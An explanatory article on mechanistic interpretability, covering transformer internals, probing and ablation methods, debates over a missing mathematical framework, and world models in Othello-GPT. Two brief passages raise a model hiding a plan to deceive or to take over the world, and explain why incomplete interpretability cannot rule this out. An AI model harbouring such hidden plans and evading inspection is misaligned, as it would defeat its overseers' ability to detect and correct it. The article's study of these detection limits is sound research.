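# Decoding the internal models of large neural networks: why no mathematical framework yet tells researchers where to start

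## What a trained network consists of and what it means to interpret it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take text as input and return a probability for every word that might come next. Their developers choose the form of the function, and an automatic procedure adjusts the constants until the predictions are good. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. One of their aims is to find internal models, which are states inside a network that correspond to the states of whatever produces its data, and that the network uses to compute its output.

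### Parameters, activations and training

The constants are the parameters, or weights. Training sets their values, which then stay the same whatever text the network receives. Activations are the numbers the network computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they change with every input. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study because it is small, has about 124 million parameters. Large models have billions or trillions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025).

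Training starts from random parameters. The procedure takes a snippet of text, lets the network predict the next word, and computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that really followed. Calculus then supplies the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, which states how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way:

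$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Over a full training run, the network makes trillions of such predictions. Nobody specifies how it should arrive at the right word, and any parameters that lower the loss are acceptable, which makes the trained network hard to interpret.

### From a text to a prediction

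Most current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Suppose the text so far is "The boy that holds the keys". A good model should give "goes" a higher probability than "go", because the subject is "boy", even though the nearest noun, "keys", is plural.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table, itself part of the parameters, supplies a vector for each token (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. With h for the residual stream and ℓ for the number of the layer, one layer amounts to two additions:

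$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses this form, which leaves out a rescaling step at the entrance of each block. The stream at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask what one component contributed.

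The first addition comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. It then multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the example, the network computes its prediction from the vector at the last position, the word "keys", so attention heads have to move any information the prediction requires about "boy" to that position.

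The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of W₁ defines one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative values with zero. The neuron outputs a single number, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction in which the neuron pushes the stream when that number is large. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

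After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The whole calculation is called a forward pass. GPT-2 Small does it in 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. In each layer, attention has roughly 2.4 million parameters and the MLP has roughly 4.7 million. The embedding table, which also serves as the unembedding matrix, has another 39 million. GPT-3, its much larger successor from 2020, has 96 layers.

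### What engineers know and what they lack

Anyone who has a network's parameters knows its forward pass completely and can compute every activation for any text. The people who trained the network also know the training procedure completely, since they wrote the loss and the update rule and chose the data. For large models, however, researchers mostly lack a description of what the trained parameters do. Such a description would state which properties of a text the network represents, where it represents them and how it combines them, and it would let a reader work out what the network will do with texts that nobody has tried. Quanta Magazine likens the data that researchers already have to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and observes that all these numbers are still not an explanation.

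Running a trained network shows what it does only on the inputs tested, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, points out that ordinary programs also accept an astronomical range of inputs and that programmers understand them anyway. They do this by reading the code, which is a short description valid for every input. The parameters of a network are also a finite description, but nobody can read it yet.

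Chris Olah, who led much of the early work in the field, compares a trained network to a compiled program whose source code is lost. The parameters correspond to the binary file, the architecture to the processor that executes it, and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. A reverse engineer who finds an instruction that adds five to a memory location learns little from it until they know what the location holds. Similarly, a parameter fixes how strongly one activation affects another, but it means little until researchers know what both activations represent.

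The comparison breaks down because a person wrote source code for the compiled program, whereas training goes straight from an objective to parameters. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* stresses that nothing like source code ever existed in between. There is therefore no original to recover, and a readable equivalent may not exist. *Tracr* (2023), a compiler from Google DeepMind, translates human-readable programs, such as ones for sorting or checking parentheses, into the parameters of a transformer. Researchers who interpret the resulting network can check their answer against the program, which they cannot do with an ordinary trained network.

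Networks also differ from programs in how they use memory. Programs mostly keep one thing in one byte, partly because processors operate on bytes, so a reverse engineer can usually guess where one variable stops and the next begins. This is harder in a network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, with no visible common theme. The residual stream is even harder to divide into variables, because one could rotate all its axes and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the network's behaviour. Its individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything.

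### Parts and tests

Because single neurons are unreliable units, researchers usually speak of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Many researchers take it to be a direction in the space of activations, and a single neuron is a special case of such a direction. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an early example, are a family of neurons that each respond to curved edges at one orientation. The definition of a feature is loose, as Olah admits. If any function of the input can count as a feature, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". That seems wrong, but it is surprisingly hard to define a feature in a way that excludes the mixture.

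A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers propose carries out one behaviour. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traces a circuit for subject-verb agreement. An attention head in layer 13 copies the subject's grammatical number to the last position, where it appears along a single direction. A later neuron responds to that direction and shifts the scores towards singular or plural verb forms.

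The tests behind claims like this vary in strength. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a chosen property, such as whether the vector at "boy" belongs to a singular or plural noun. Using a probe does not change how the network runs.

Ablation means removing part of a network's internal activity and recording how the output changes. Researchers can set a neuron's activation to zero, replace it with its average value, or delete one direction from an activation vector. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) deleted plural-noun features from the subject of phrases such as "the men in the park", and the model then continued the phrases with singular verbs.

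Activation patching replaces an activation by the value it had during a run on a different text. If x is the input, S the chosen component, h̃ the borrowed value and M some measure of the output, such as the logit of "goes" minus the logit of "go", then the effect of the patch is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

where f is the network. In the agreement study, patching the residual stream at the subject noun in the early layers was enough to make the predicted verb switch to the number of the other noun.

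### Information present and information used

The sentence "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" illustrates the difference between observing and intervening. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses it to introduce a study of BERT, an older Google transformer that fills in a hidden word instead of continuing a text. The researchers hid the verb and checked whether the model gave "goes" a higher probability than "go".

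Their linear probe takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers at a word's position and converts it into a probability of "singular". At every layer, such probes removed nearly all uncertainty about whether nouns and verbs were singular or plural, so the information is there. But a probe of this kind should find "plural" at "keys" as easily as it finds "singular" at "boy", and the model must not use the number of "keys" when it chooses the verb. A probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the information. A probe can also succeed because it is flexible enough to work out the property by itself. To control for this, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and counting only the accuracy that the original probe achieves beyond that.

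To find out whether BERT uses the information, Lasri and colleagues took it away. If θ is the direction that the probe has found, they subtract from each vector r its component along θ:

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta^{\top} r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

Another probe may still find number along some other direction, so they repeat the removal until no linear probe can extract it. Then they run the rest of the network and check the verb. BERT became worse at agreement, which is the evidence that it relies on a linear encoding of number and does not merely contain one. Probing alone could not have established this or the method's other two findings: BERT encodes noun number and verb number in separate subspaces, and the information passes from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

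Newer work finds that information can be present within a single decoder model without being used. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, Solinsky and Pakhomov found more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb when altered. A list of everything readable at the noun would therefore include parts that do nothing for agreement. Their main results held in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found, in each of six language models, one direction at the last position that governs agreement. Removing it degraded the choice of verb. Flipping its sign made the models prefer verbs with the wrong grammatical number, and the effect persisted throughout freely generated text.

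The results of interventions can also be ambiguous. If an ablation does not change the output, the network may hold a second copy of the information, or other components may compensate for the missing one, an effect that Quanta Magazine reports under the name "emergent self-repair". If the output does change, the ablation may have damaged something besides its target. Even a successful intervention does not show that the experimenter picked the right unit. Studying the same small piece of grammar, one team found separate subspaces for nouns and verbs, another found a handful of learned features, and a third found a single direction. The teams studied different models and looked in different places, so their findings need not conflict, but the experiments do not establish which kind of part a description should use.

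### A short history

Researchers have studied the internal representations of neural networks since the 1980s. According to Barez and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that a network can learn distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern over many units, and Jeffrey Elman was soon plotting the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. When deep learning began to succeed in practice, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014) visualised what the layers of an image classifier respond to and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns later. Others found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Probes were the main method from about 2016 to 2019 and produced a long catalogue of what activations contain. The "Circuits" programme, which Olah and colleagues launched in 2020 after thousands of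 hours studying individual neurons, examined the connections between neurons. It proposed that features are the basic units of networks, that weights join them into circuits which people can read as algorithms, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though the team called these claims speculative. Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers in 2021, starting with models of at most two layers and no MLPs, because MLP neurons had proved much harder to understand. Researchers commonly suspected that the reason was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, became the main tool for separating such features. By mid-2024 Anthropic had used one to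 extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

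## The claim that the mathematics is missing, and what a framework would have to provide

The three teams that studied subject-verb agreement each described this small piece of grammar in terms of a different kind of component, and they had no rule for choosing between the three kinds. Researchers who say their field lacks its mathematics have gaps like this in mind, but their claims differ. Some say only that the field has no agreed definitions. Others say it has no procedure for finding where to begin, and a few suspect that no usable mathematics of trained networks can exist.

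### Who claims what

Researchers largely agree that definitions are missing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind among others, reports that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature, although the most popular family of methods exists to find features. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) argues that without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify mechanistic explanations, compare them or combine them into larger ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has not yet settled on its basic concepts and methods.

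The lack of a starting point is a separate complaint, because defining something exactly may not make it easier to find. Prime factors are easy to define, for example, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find those of a very large number. Sharkey and colleagues discuss attempts to ground interpretability in the theory of causality. These attempts have not yet produced a standard set of causal mediators, the internal parts through which an input affects the output, and the reviewers ask how researchers should find these mediators. Gauderis and colleagues have a similar reservation about causal abstraction, a formal theory that compares a network with a simpler causal model. They call it rigorous for testing a hypothesis, but the researcher must already have the simpler model and know which decompositions to search.

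The claim that no such mathematics can exist mostly appears in print as a doubt. OpenAI, in a passage that Arbesman quotes in *‘Naches’ for our Machines*, compares the study of networks with neuroscience and writes that a network's overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* cites its author's 2024 remark that networks may never be perfectly explainable, and quotes Chris Olah's worry that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". But a network without a perfect explanation could still have one that is good enough to predict most of its behaviour. Proving that no such mathematics can exist would also require an exact definition of an explanation, which the field does not have.

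A more general argument for impossibility starts from physics. Mathematics describes the physical world remarkably well, perhaps because something about nature suits it, and a network shaped by gradient descent may lack that something. One can answer that a network running on a chip is as physical as a steam engine, and that its human origin is no reason why equations should fail to describe it. I find this answer correct but insufficient

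Equations for a neural network already exist in the forward pass and the update rule. It is unclear whether a shorter set of laws also exists at the level of features or circuits, and the fact that a network is physical does not guarantee it. Interpretability therefore depends on a hope that Ayonrinde and Jaburi made into an explicit conjecture in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. As Gauderis and colleagues cite it, the conjecture is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that holds implicit explanatory knowledge.

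Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are the clearest opponents of the pessimists. They agree that no unified framework explains why or how networks learn to perform so well, but they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. They also point to regularities that hold across many networks, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and data. However, they expect a theory that is mainly about training and mostly describes coarse statistics. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Even a completely successful theory of this kind might not identify the direction that represents whether "boy" is singular or plural.

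### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a missing framework runs as follows.

1. The parameters determine everything a network computes, and anyone who has them can work out its output for any input.
2. An explanation must be something other than the parameters, namely a shorter account, in terms of internal parts, that people can use.
3. One set of parameters admits many divisions into parts, and each division admits many accounts of what the parts do.
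4. Nobody can test all these candidates one by one.
5. Researchers therefore need definitions, tests and procedures that do not come with the parameters.
6. No such set has won general acceptance.

The first premise follows from the definition of a forward pass. Requiring a shorter account is a choice about what counts as an explanation, and someone who only wants to run the network can ignore it. There is good evidence that a network can be divided in many ways. One can rotate the axes of the residual stream without changing the network's behaviour, and Gauderis and colleagues add that one can also flatten a computation from several layers into fewer, or spread it over more, so even the boundaries between layers are partly arbitrary choices of implementation.

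Simple counting supports the premise about testing. If a circuit is any subset of GPT-2 Small's 156 attention heads and MLPs, the number of possible circuits is

$$2^{156} \approx 9 \times 10^{46}$$

A computer that tested a billion candidates per second would need about 10²⁰ times the present age of the universe to test them all. Researchers instead use shortcuts, but every shortcut assumes something about where the explanation lies, and the argument concerns what justifies that assumption. The word "acceptance" matters in the final premise because Gauderis and colleagues, among others, have proposed frameworks.

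If the argument holds, a framework has to provide a definition of the target, a unit of description, a test of correctness, a criterion for choosing one explanation among those that pass, a feasible search with a definite starting point, and an account of what the explanation leaves out.

Topology, the branch of mathematics that studies shapes without regard to stretching or bending, has an example that meets all six requirements. However the surface of a ball is cut into polygons, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6, and a tetrahedron gives 4 − 6 + 4. For the surface of a ring doughnut, the result is always 0. The target is the shape, the units are corners, edges and faces, and there are simple rules for a legitimate cut. Different cuts give the same number, so it does not matter where one starts. Topologists also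 know which properties don't affect the number, including every length and angle. Interpretability researchers get different answers when they cut up a network differently, and they often can't tell which differences matter.

### What researchers cannot do without each of them

Without a definition of what counts as an explanation, two people who disagree about whether someone has explained a behaviour have no way to settle it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals. These standards are very different, because a researcher may learn to make a model more polite by adding a vector to its activations and still be unable to predict what it will do with an unusual text. Gauderis and colleagues separate explanations that only reproduce a network's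 outputs from those whose intermediate steps also match the network's. The explanation "the verb agrees with the subject" predicts BERT's choice of verbs well, but it omits the intermediate steps through other words that Lasri and colleagues found.

Researchers cannot report that they have described half of a network's features without knowing what counts as one feature. Williams and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the word "feature", which sometimes refers to something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. This distinction clarifies the term but does not establish what the vehicle is. Attention heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span several layers. Sparse autoencoders provide learned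 features instead, but how fine or coarse these are depends on the experimenter's settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that such features are underdetermined as mechanisms, because the network's activity can also be decomposed in other ways.

A famous fish shows what happens without a proper test of correctness. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found places in the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately left out a correction for the number of comparisons

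If a brain scan consists of 50,000 small volumes and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 50 will give false alarms even if the brain is dead. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar cases from AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses and to state its uncertainty.

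A plain pass or fail would not be enough either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects to a yes-or-no definition on the ground that explanations vary in quality and completeness. Barez and colleagues propose scores. With S for the components that an explanation names, S̄ for all the others, and the remaining symbols as in activation patching, the scores, averaged over inputs x, are

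$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))]}{\mathbb{E}\,[M(f(x))]}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[M(f(x_{[\bar S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))]}{\mathbb{E}\,[M(f(x))]}$$

Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the experimenter replaces the activations of the named components. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the experimenter replaces the activations of all the other components instead.

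Several explanations can pass the same test, so a framework also needs a criterion for choosing between them. Suppose that two attention heads, A and B, both copy the subject's number to the last position, that later layers need only one copy, and that the behaviour vanishes if both heads are removed. If only the heads are tested and the rest of the network is left intact, each head alone has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1. The pair scores 1 on both measures, but so does the pair together with any number of idle heads. Choosing the smallest sufficient circuit leaves a tie between head A and head B. A researcher who settles on head A and switches it off to stop the behaviour will fail because head B still supplies the copy, even though head A had a perfect sufficiency score.

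Williams and colleagues doubt that researchers should look for one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. A framework therefore need not choose between an account in terms of features and one in terms of neurons if one spells out the other, since both can be right. But if two accounts at the same level predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong, and the framework still has to specify which experiment would decide between them.

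Even with perfect definitions and tests, researchers would need candidates to apply them to. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of finding them. In reverse engineering, researchers divide the network into parts and then ask what each part does. In concept-based work, they start with a concept and look for parts that correspond to it. Starting with concepts takes less computation, but it can only find what someone has already thought of. For example, a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) used a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. Dividing the network avoids this limitation but requires considerable computation. To decompose a model with sparse autoencoders and related methods, researchers train an extra network for each layer, typically with more parameters than the layer itself.

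Researchers most need to know what an explanation leaves out when they want to show that a network does not do something. An incomplete list of features can show that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but it can show that the model does not represent a plan to deceive only if the gaps in the list are known to be harmless. Those gaps can be large. In a 2024 experiment that Sharkey and colleagues report, Gao and colleagues inserted a sparse dictionary of 16 million learned features into GPT-4 in place of the original activations. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Researchers can put everything the features failed to capture into an "error node" so that the total matches the original activations, but nobody can interpret what the node contains.

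### How published lists compare

Two recent surveys contain lists that largely overlap. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation, and treat a failed validation as a reason to revise either of the first two steps. Barez and colleagues evaluate finished explanations for attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

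| Requirement | Sharkey and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the target | Prediction from mechanisms, or practical goals | The user chooses the model, layers and behaviour |
| Unit of description | Open problem: what a feature is | Any component |
| Test of correctness | Validation | Attribution faithfulness, causal validity |
| One explanation among those that fit | Hope for natural "joints"; no standard mediators yet | Stability, as indirect evidence |
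| Affordable search | Cost of current methods; automation | No separate dimension |
| Account of what is left out | Reconstruction errors | Completeness |

Barez and colleagues define attribution faithfulness as agreement between the importance a method assigns to a component and the measured effect of intervening on it. They measure completeness partly by the share of variation in the activations that the explanation fails to reproduce. Stability is agreement between repeated runs with different random seeds, settings or paraphrases of the input. Disagreement between runs is good evidence that the data do not single out one explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because all the runs use the same method and may share its bias.

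The table has no row for Barez and colleagues' dimension of human interpretability because the definition of the target used here already requires an explanation that people can use. The simplest measure of this dimension is how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it. Listing it separately does have an advantage, because researchers may mistake a persuasive explanation for a faithful one. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that their metrics are not uniquely correct and that the thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding. Their scheme therefore organises the testing of explanations but does not supply the missing theory.

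Simon and colleagues want their theory of training to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "humble" they mean explicit about where the theory stops working, which is similar to the account of omissions. They also insist on the right level of detail, since a map as detailed as the world would be useless. Their list has no criterion for choosing between rival explanations of one network, which is understandable for a theory of aggregate behaviour.

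In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes starting from a Darwinian picture, in which circuits survive or disappear under gradient descent as organisms do under natural selection, and assuming that only a formal way of drawing circuit boundaries was missing. But the picture's predictions vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious choices do not seem consistent with each other. The essayist now considers these definitions the main problem and calls for a clearer ontology of computation, meaning an account of what kinds of things a computation consists of. The essay's incomplete proposal is to look for parts that training selects together. This would address the unit of description and the starting point together, while most of the other lists treat them separately.

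### Whether a science needs its theory first

It is tempting to conclude that research cannot properly begin until someone supplies the framework. The history of science does not support this. Simon and colleagues cite the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot analysed the limits of such machines in 1824. In modern terms, Carnot's result is that an engine working between a hot temperature T_h and a cold temperature T_c, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most the fraction

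$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of the heat it takes in into work. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, that is about 19 per cent. Engineers had improved their engines for decades without knowing the limit. The theory told them how much room for improvement was left and which changes could not help.

Interpretability lacks an agreed measure of success, which steam engineers had long before they had a theory of heat. They could compare engines by the amount of water each one raised per bushel of coal, a measure that a mine owner and an engine builder could both accept. Interpretability researchers have many measures but don't agree on which one counts.

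The discovery of Neptune shows how a theory can tell researchers where to look. Uranus was straying from its calculated path, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravitation to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. In Berlin, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the spot and found the planet on the first night, within one degree of the prediction. Without the calculation, astronomers would have had to compare star charts over a large part of the sky. Le Verrier later attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, but astronomers searched for decades and the planet did not exist. Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that the irregularity came from the limits of Newton's theory.

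Something similar may have happened in interpretability with superposition. The Circuits programme of Olah and colleagues started from observation, and researchers then used the superposition hypothesis to decide what to look for. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October 2026 that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. One example is the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now takes it to detect pointed objects, since it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. On Cammarata's view, researchers should go back to studying the network's own neurons and circuits directly.

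In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small. Using current AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. That is considerable progress without a general theory, although one main meaning is less than a full account of what a neuron does. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, because a neuron for pointed objects could combine with a neuron for socks as part of a plan to take over the world. Describing more neurons one at a time would not resolve this objection, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons.

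## What it means for a network to contain an internal model

A network contains an internal model if its neurons jointly keep track of something outside the network. The claim that they do can be weak or strong, and even a complete catalogue of the neurons does not show whether it is true. Researchers usually call such a model a "world model", but they use the term loosely. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and they propose definitions that an experimenter can test.

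### Three grades of internal model

Suppose a network is given the moves of a board game and predicts the next one. The world is the board, but the network's input contains only the list of moves. Let w be the state of the world, x the input that results from it, z(x) the network's activations at some layer, and φ(w) the part of the state that interests the researcher, such as the contents of each square.

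The weakest claim is that the state is readable. There must be a function g with

$$g(z(x)) = \varphi(w)$$

and g must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance, for instance the linear ones. Without this restriction the definition would be empty, because the moves already determine the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. If an equally simple function can read the state from the raw input, the network need not have learned anything. If one can read it from the output, the task itself forced the network to represent it. Where the data leave the state uncertain, the thing to look for is a probability for each possible state, as in work on belief-state geometry.

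A stronger claim is that the network uses the state. Let f₂ be the part of the network after the chosen layer, and h some aspect of the output, such as which moves get a high probability. Then there should be a function φ₂ with

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

so that this aspect of the output depends on the activations only through the readable state. The equation should also hold for activations that an experimenter has altered, which makes interventions the natural test. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. When they fixed the neuron at one value the network wrote favourable text, and at another value it wrote unfavourable text. The neuron did not determine the next character, so it is only a partial model of the reviewer.

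The strongest claim is that the transitions match. If an event a takes the world from state q to state T(q, a), then the network's state should change in the same way:

$$g(z(xa)) = T\big(g(z(x)),\,a\big)$$

where xa is the input x followed by a. A read-out that was correct for every history would satisfy this automatically. Real read-outs make mistakes, and a network can also retain details of the history that no longer matter to the state and let them affect its predictions. Researchers therefore test transitions by comparing what a network predicts after different histories. A state that is readable and used is enough for an internal model, but matching transitions are needed before anyone can rely on the model for questions about what would happen next.

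### A lookup table and an unused map

A table could perfectly predict the legal next moves in noughts and crosses by listing them in a separate row for every possible sequence of moves, about 550,000 rows in all. The game has only 5,478 different positions, but sequences that lead to the same position occupy unrelated rows, so nothing in the table corresponds to a position. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a similar example and think it unhelpful to say that such a system has a model of the game.

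The table would pass any test of transitions that uses only outputs, since its predictions obey the rules after every sequence. Such a test can provide evidence against an internal model but cannot establish that one exists. Probes can also mislead. Suppose the table's "activations" are 550,000 numbers, all zero except for a one at the current row. A linear probe trained on every row would read the position perfectly, because it can store a separate answer for each row. It would fail on rows missing from its training data, so researchers have to score probes on histories left out of training.

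A network's activations could fall into two halves, where the first half holds an accurate map of the board and the later layers use only the second. Researchers could decode the map, but like the number of "keys" in the agreement example, it would play no part in the output. When activations have hundreds of dimensions, some linear function will probably pick out a simple aspect of the world that the network never uses.

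### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns to place discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore alter squares far from the one where the disc is placed. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer with 8 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of moves, drawn from a vocabulary of 60 squares, with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and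 still only 0.02 per cent of its predictions were illegal.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for a network with random parameters. Probes with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.7 per cent in layer 7 of the trained network, but about 26 per cent on the random network. That gap is good evidence that the trained network, not the probe, had computed the state of the board.

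To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded a different disc there. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves in the altered position. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, the altered position could not arise in any legal game, so a memorised list of games would not include it. The average error in these cases fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

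The team concluded that the representation was inherently nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network and showed that the difficulty came from the choice of labels. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with at most 75 per cent using "black" and "white". A linear function cannot convert "mine" to "black" because the conversion depends on whose turn it is, which changes after every move. The new labels also made intervening simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the residual stream changed the network's representation of the disc there and reduced the error from 2.72 to 0.10.

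The network was the same in both studies. Its model of the board looked complicated until someone guessed which variables made it simple, with no theory to guide the choice. The finding has since proved fairly general. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. The features were also very similar across models.

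### A board built from local rules

A transformer cannot follow a game of Othello within one forward pass by updating the board after each move, as a person would. Each update depends on the one before, and a game can last 60 moves while the network has 8 layers. Researchers who traced the computation in 2024 found that the network uses many narrow rules instead. One neuron in an early layer implements roughly this rule: if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule applies only to that part of the board, and it misfires when B4 or C4 is "mine", a mistake that later layers correct.

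The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, and in three of the later layers the researchers found neurons that detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. They could not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside the rules, but thought it less likely.

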